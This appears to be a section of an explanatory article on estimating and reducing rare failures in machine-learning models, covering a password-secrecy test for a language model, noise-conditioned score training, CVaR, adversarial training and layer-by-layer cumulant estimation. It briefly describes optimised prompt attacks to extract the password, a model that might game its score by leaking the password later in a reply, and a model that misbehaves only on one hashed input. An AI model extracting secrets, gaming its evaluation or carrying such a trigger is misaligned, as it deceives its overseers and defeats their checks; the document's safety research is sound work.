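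In the main test, a language model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so most evaluation sets of 44 prompts contained none, while most deployment sets of 891 contained at least one. The new training method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with a factor of less than 6 for training the model directly to keep the password secret. Both methods lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the new method made the model more predictable than direct training did, but not safer.

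In a simulated world with rare traps, it improved the forecast by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher reward. A further correction to the forecasts raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

The method needs a training set large enough to contain the rare kinds of input, and it relies on new rare inputs resembling them. It can spare a developer from running a huge evaluation every time, but it can't make the model predictable on kinds of attack missing from the training set. The model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer responses from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 responses, and the trained models leaked it in none.

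### Moving training examples into empty regions

Developers can sometimes create training examples in a rare region instead of estimating errors there. Song and Ermon (2019) did this in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* for a forerunner of today's diffusion image generators. Their network learns the *score* of the data distribution, which is the slope of the logarithm of its probability density. At any point, the score is an arrow pointing in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. To generate an image, the program starts from random pixels and repeatedly follows the arrow, with some added randomness.

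Training minimises the squared error of the arrows, averaged over the data distribution. Errors where data are rare therefore have little weight, but the generator starts in such a region. Song and Ermon demonstrated the problem with two round clusters of points in a plane, centred at (−5, −5) and (5, 5), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The second cluster held four fifths of the points. The learned arrows were accurate only near the two centres.

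A strip two units wide halfway between the clusters contains only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the probability, so even a very large sample will probably miss it. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every point, the strip contains about 6%. Song and Ermon trained one network on data with many different amounts of noise and gave it the amount as an input. Their generator starts with the arrows for the noisiest data and gradually moves to those for nearly clean data, so it mostly uses each set of arrows where that set had training examples.

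This works because the right answer for a noisy example comes from the original data and the known noise. On average, the direction from a noisy example back to the clean examples gives the arrow for the noisy distribution. A classifier has no such guarantee, because noise can make the original label wrong. For example, if the noise turns a picture of a cat into grey static, the label "cat" may no longer be right.

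Because of the noise, the network also learns the arrows of a blurred distribution, and its arrows for clean data can still be wrong between the clusters. Generation avoids most of those errors because the images are nearly finished by the time it uses the clean-data arrows. Someone who used those arrows to judge a strange image could still misjudge it.

### Training on the worst cases

Developers can also change which errors the loss counts. The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is roughly the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, gives the standard definition,

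CVaR = the lowest value, over all θ, of θ + E[max(0, L − θ)] / (1 − β),

where L is the loss, E is the average over the distribution, and 1 − β is the share of cases that count as worst. The number θ acts as a threshold, and only losses above it affect the average.

If the training objective averages the loss over only the worst 1% of examples, an error can count up to a hundred times as much as in the ordinary average. A context with probability one in a million would still have a weight of at most 10⁻⁴. Giving it full weight would require averaging over only the worst one-millionth of examples, which is a single example in a sample of a million.

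CVaR also selects cases by their loss, and a case can have a high loss through bad luck instead of a bad prediction. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.99 in the common context and 0.9 in the rare one, and the model gives 0.99 and 0.1. In the common context, the 1% of answers that are "no" each have a loss of 4.61 nats. In the rare context, the model's mistake usually leads to a loss of 2.30 nats, which is too low to be among the worst 1%. Minimising the CVaR for the worst 1% would therefore begin by lowering the correct 0.99. The rare mistake would start to count only once that probability had fallen to about 0.9, where a "no" in the common context also has a loss of 2.30 nats. At the minimum, the model would give about 0.5 in both contexts, so CVaR of the log loss is not a proper loss.

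If every error has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, a model with error rate e has a CVaR of e/(1 − β), up to a maximum of 1, so minimising the error rate also minimises CVaR. Holland shows that many other measures of the worst cases reduce to the error rate in the same way. Even with log loss, a network that fits every training example has almost no high-loss cases left to weight. Reweighting and group-robust training had the same problem. Weighting also cannot include cases that are missing from the sample.

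In *adversarial training*, developers search for inputs that cause failures and add them to the training data with the right answers. This raises δ in the bound E/δ. If a region's share of the training data rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1% and the total excess loss E stays the same, the bound falls by a factor of ten thousand.

Training on the inputs that a search finds improves the bound only for similar inputs. Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others, and KataGo's repeated losses to attacks that use slightly different rings of stones fit this pattern. Such training would not change a model that misbehaves only on an input with a particular hash, because the search would not find that input.

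Wu and Hilton show that adversarial training is a case of a more general method, which estimates the probability of a failure and adjusts the model to lower the estimate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, lowering it means finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. But an estimate from activation extrapolation also depends on the model's parameters, and developers could lower it without finding any failures. This is why Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation even though importance sampling did better in their experiments.

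### Calculating failure rates from the parameters

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since developed a method that doesn't run any samples through the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formula for the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes that distribution.

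For example, suppose a single unit computes a weighted sum of independent standard normal inputs, and its squared weights sum to 0.36. The output then follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6. It exceeds 3, which is five standard deviations above the mean, with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. We can calculate this from the weights without sampling any inputs, and we can also see how to make the event rarer. If training reduces the sum of squared weights to 0.25, the probability falls to about 10⁻⁹.

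After the first layer, the distribution is no longer normal, and calculating it exactly is usually impractical. The method instead describes it approximately by its *cumulants*, which are the mean of each unit, the covariance of each pair, and higher-order numbers that measure departures from a normal distribution. It calculates these layer by layer and ignores those above a chosen order. The rarity is in the inputs, and the method makes up for the missing data by assuming that the ignored cumulants hardly matter. This assumption is good in a wide network with random weights.

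For such networks, Wu and colleagues proved that the method can reach a given small error with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when it had four. With eight hidden layers, keeping cumulants up to the fourth order was worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current programs are slower than one would expect from the counts.

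The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit in the fourth hidden layer exceeded a threshold of 3. For probabilities of around two in a million, the method's typical error was below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Drawing that many samples instead would give a worse estimate than always guessing zero. The method remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities of around two in a hundred million.

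They also used the estimates for training. A network 8 units wide learned to imitate a random network 16 units wide by gradient descent on the estimated loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, possibly because the guarantees no longer apply once learning makes the network's weights non-random.

The larger proposal is *mechanistic training*, in which developers would train a model on a calculated loss throughout. Suppose a dangerous event has an enormous loss but is so rare that no training sample includes it. Ordinary training would not account for it, but a calculated loss could include its probability and so train the model to avoid it. Wu and colleagues hope this would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophic failures. No experiment has yet shown this, even in a small trained network.

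They propose treating a trained network's weights as a learned structure plus a random remainder. They expect that finding the structure will require a record of how training produced it. The method also needs a formula for the inputs, which might exist for a board game or a simulated environment but not for photographs or users' questions.

Developers would also have to define the dangerous event precisely. Wu and Hilton suggest defining it by a second language model's answer to a fixed question about the output, such as whether a program contains a bug. The calculation would then have to cover the second model too, including its mistakes on unusual programs.
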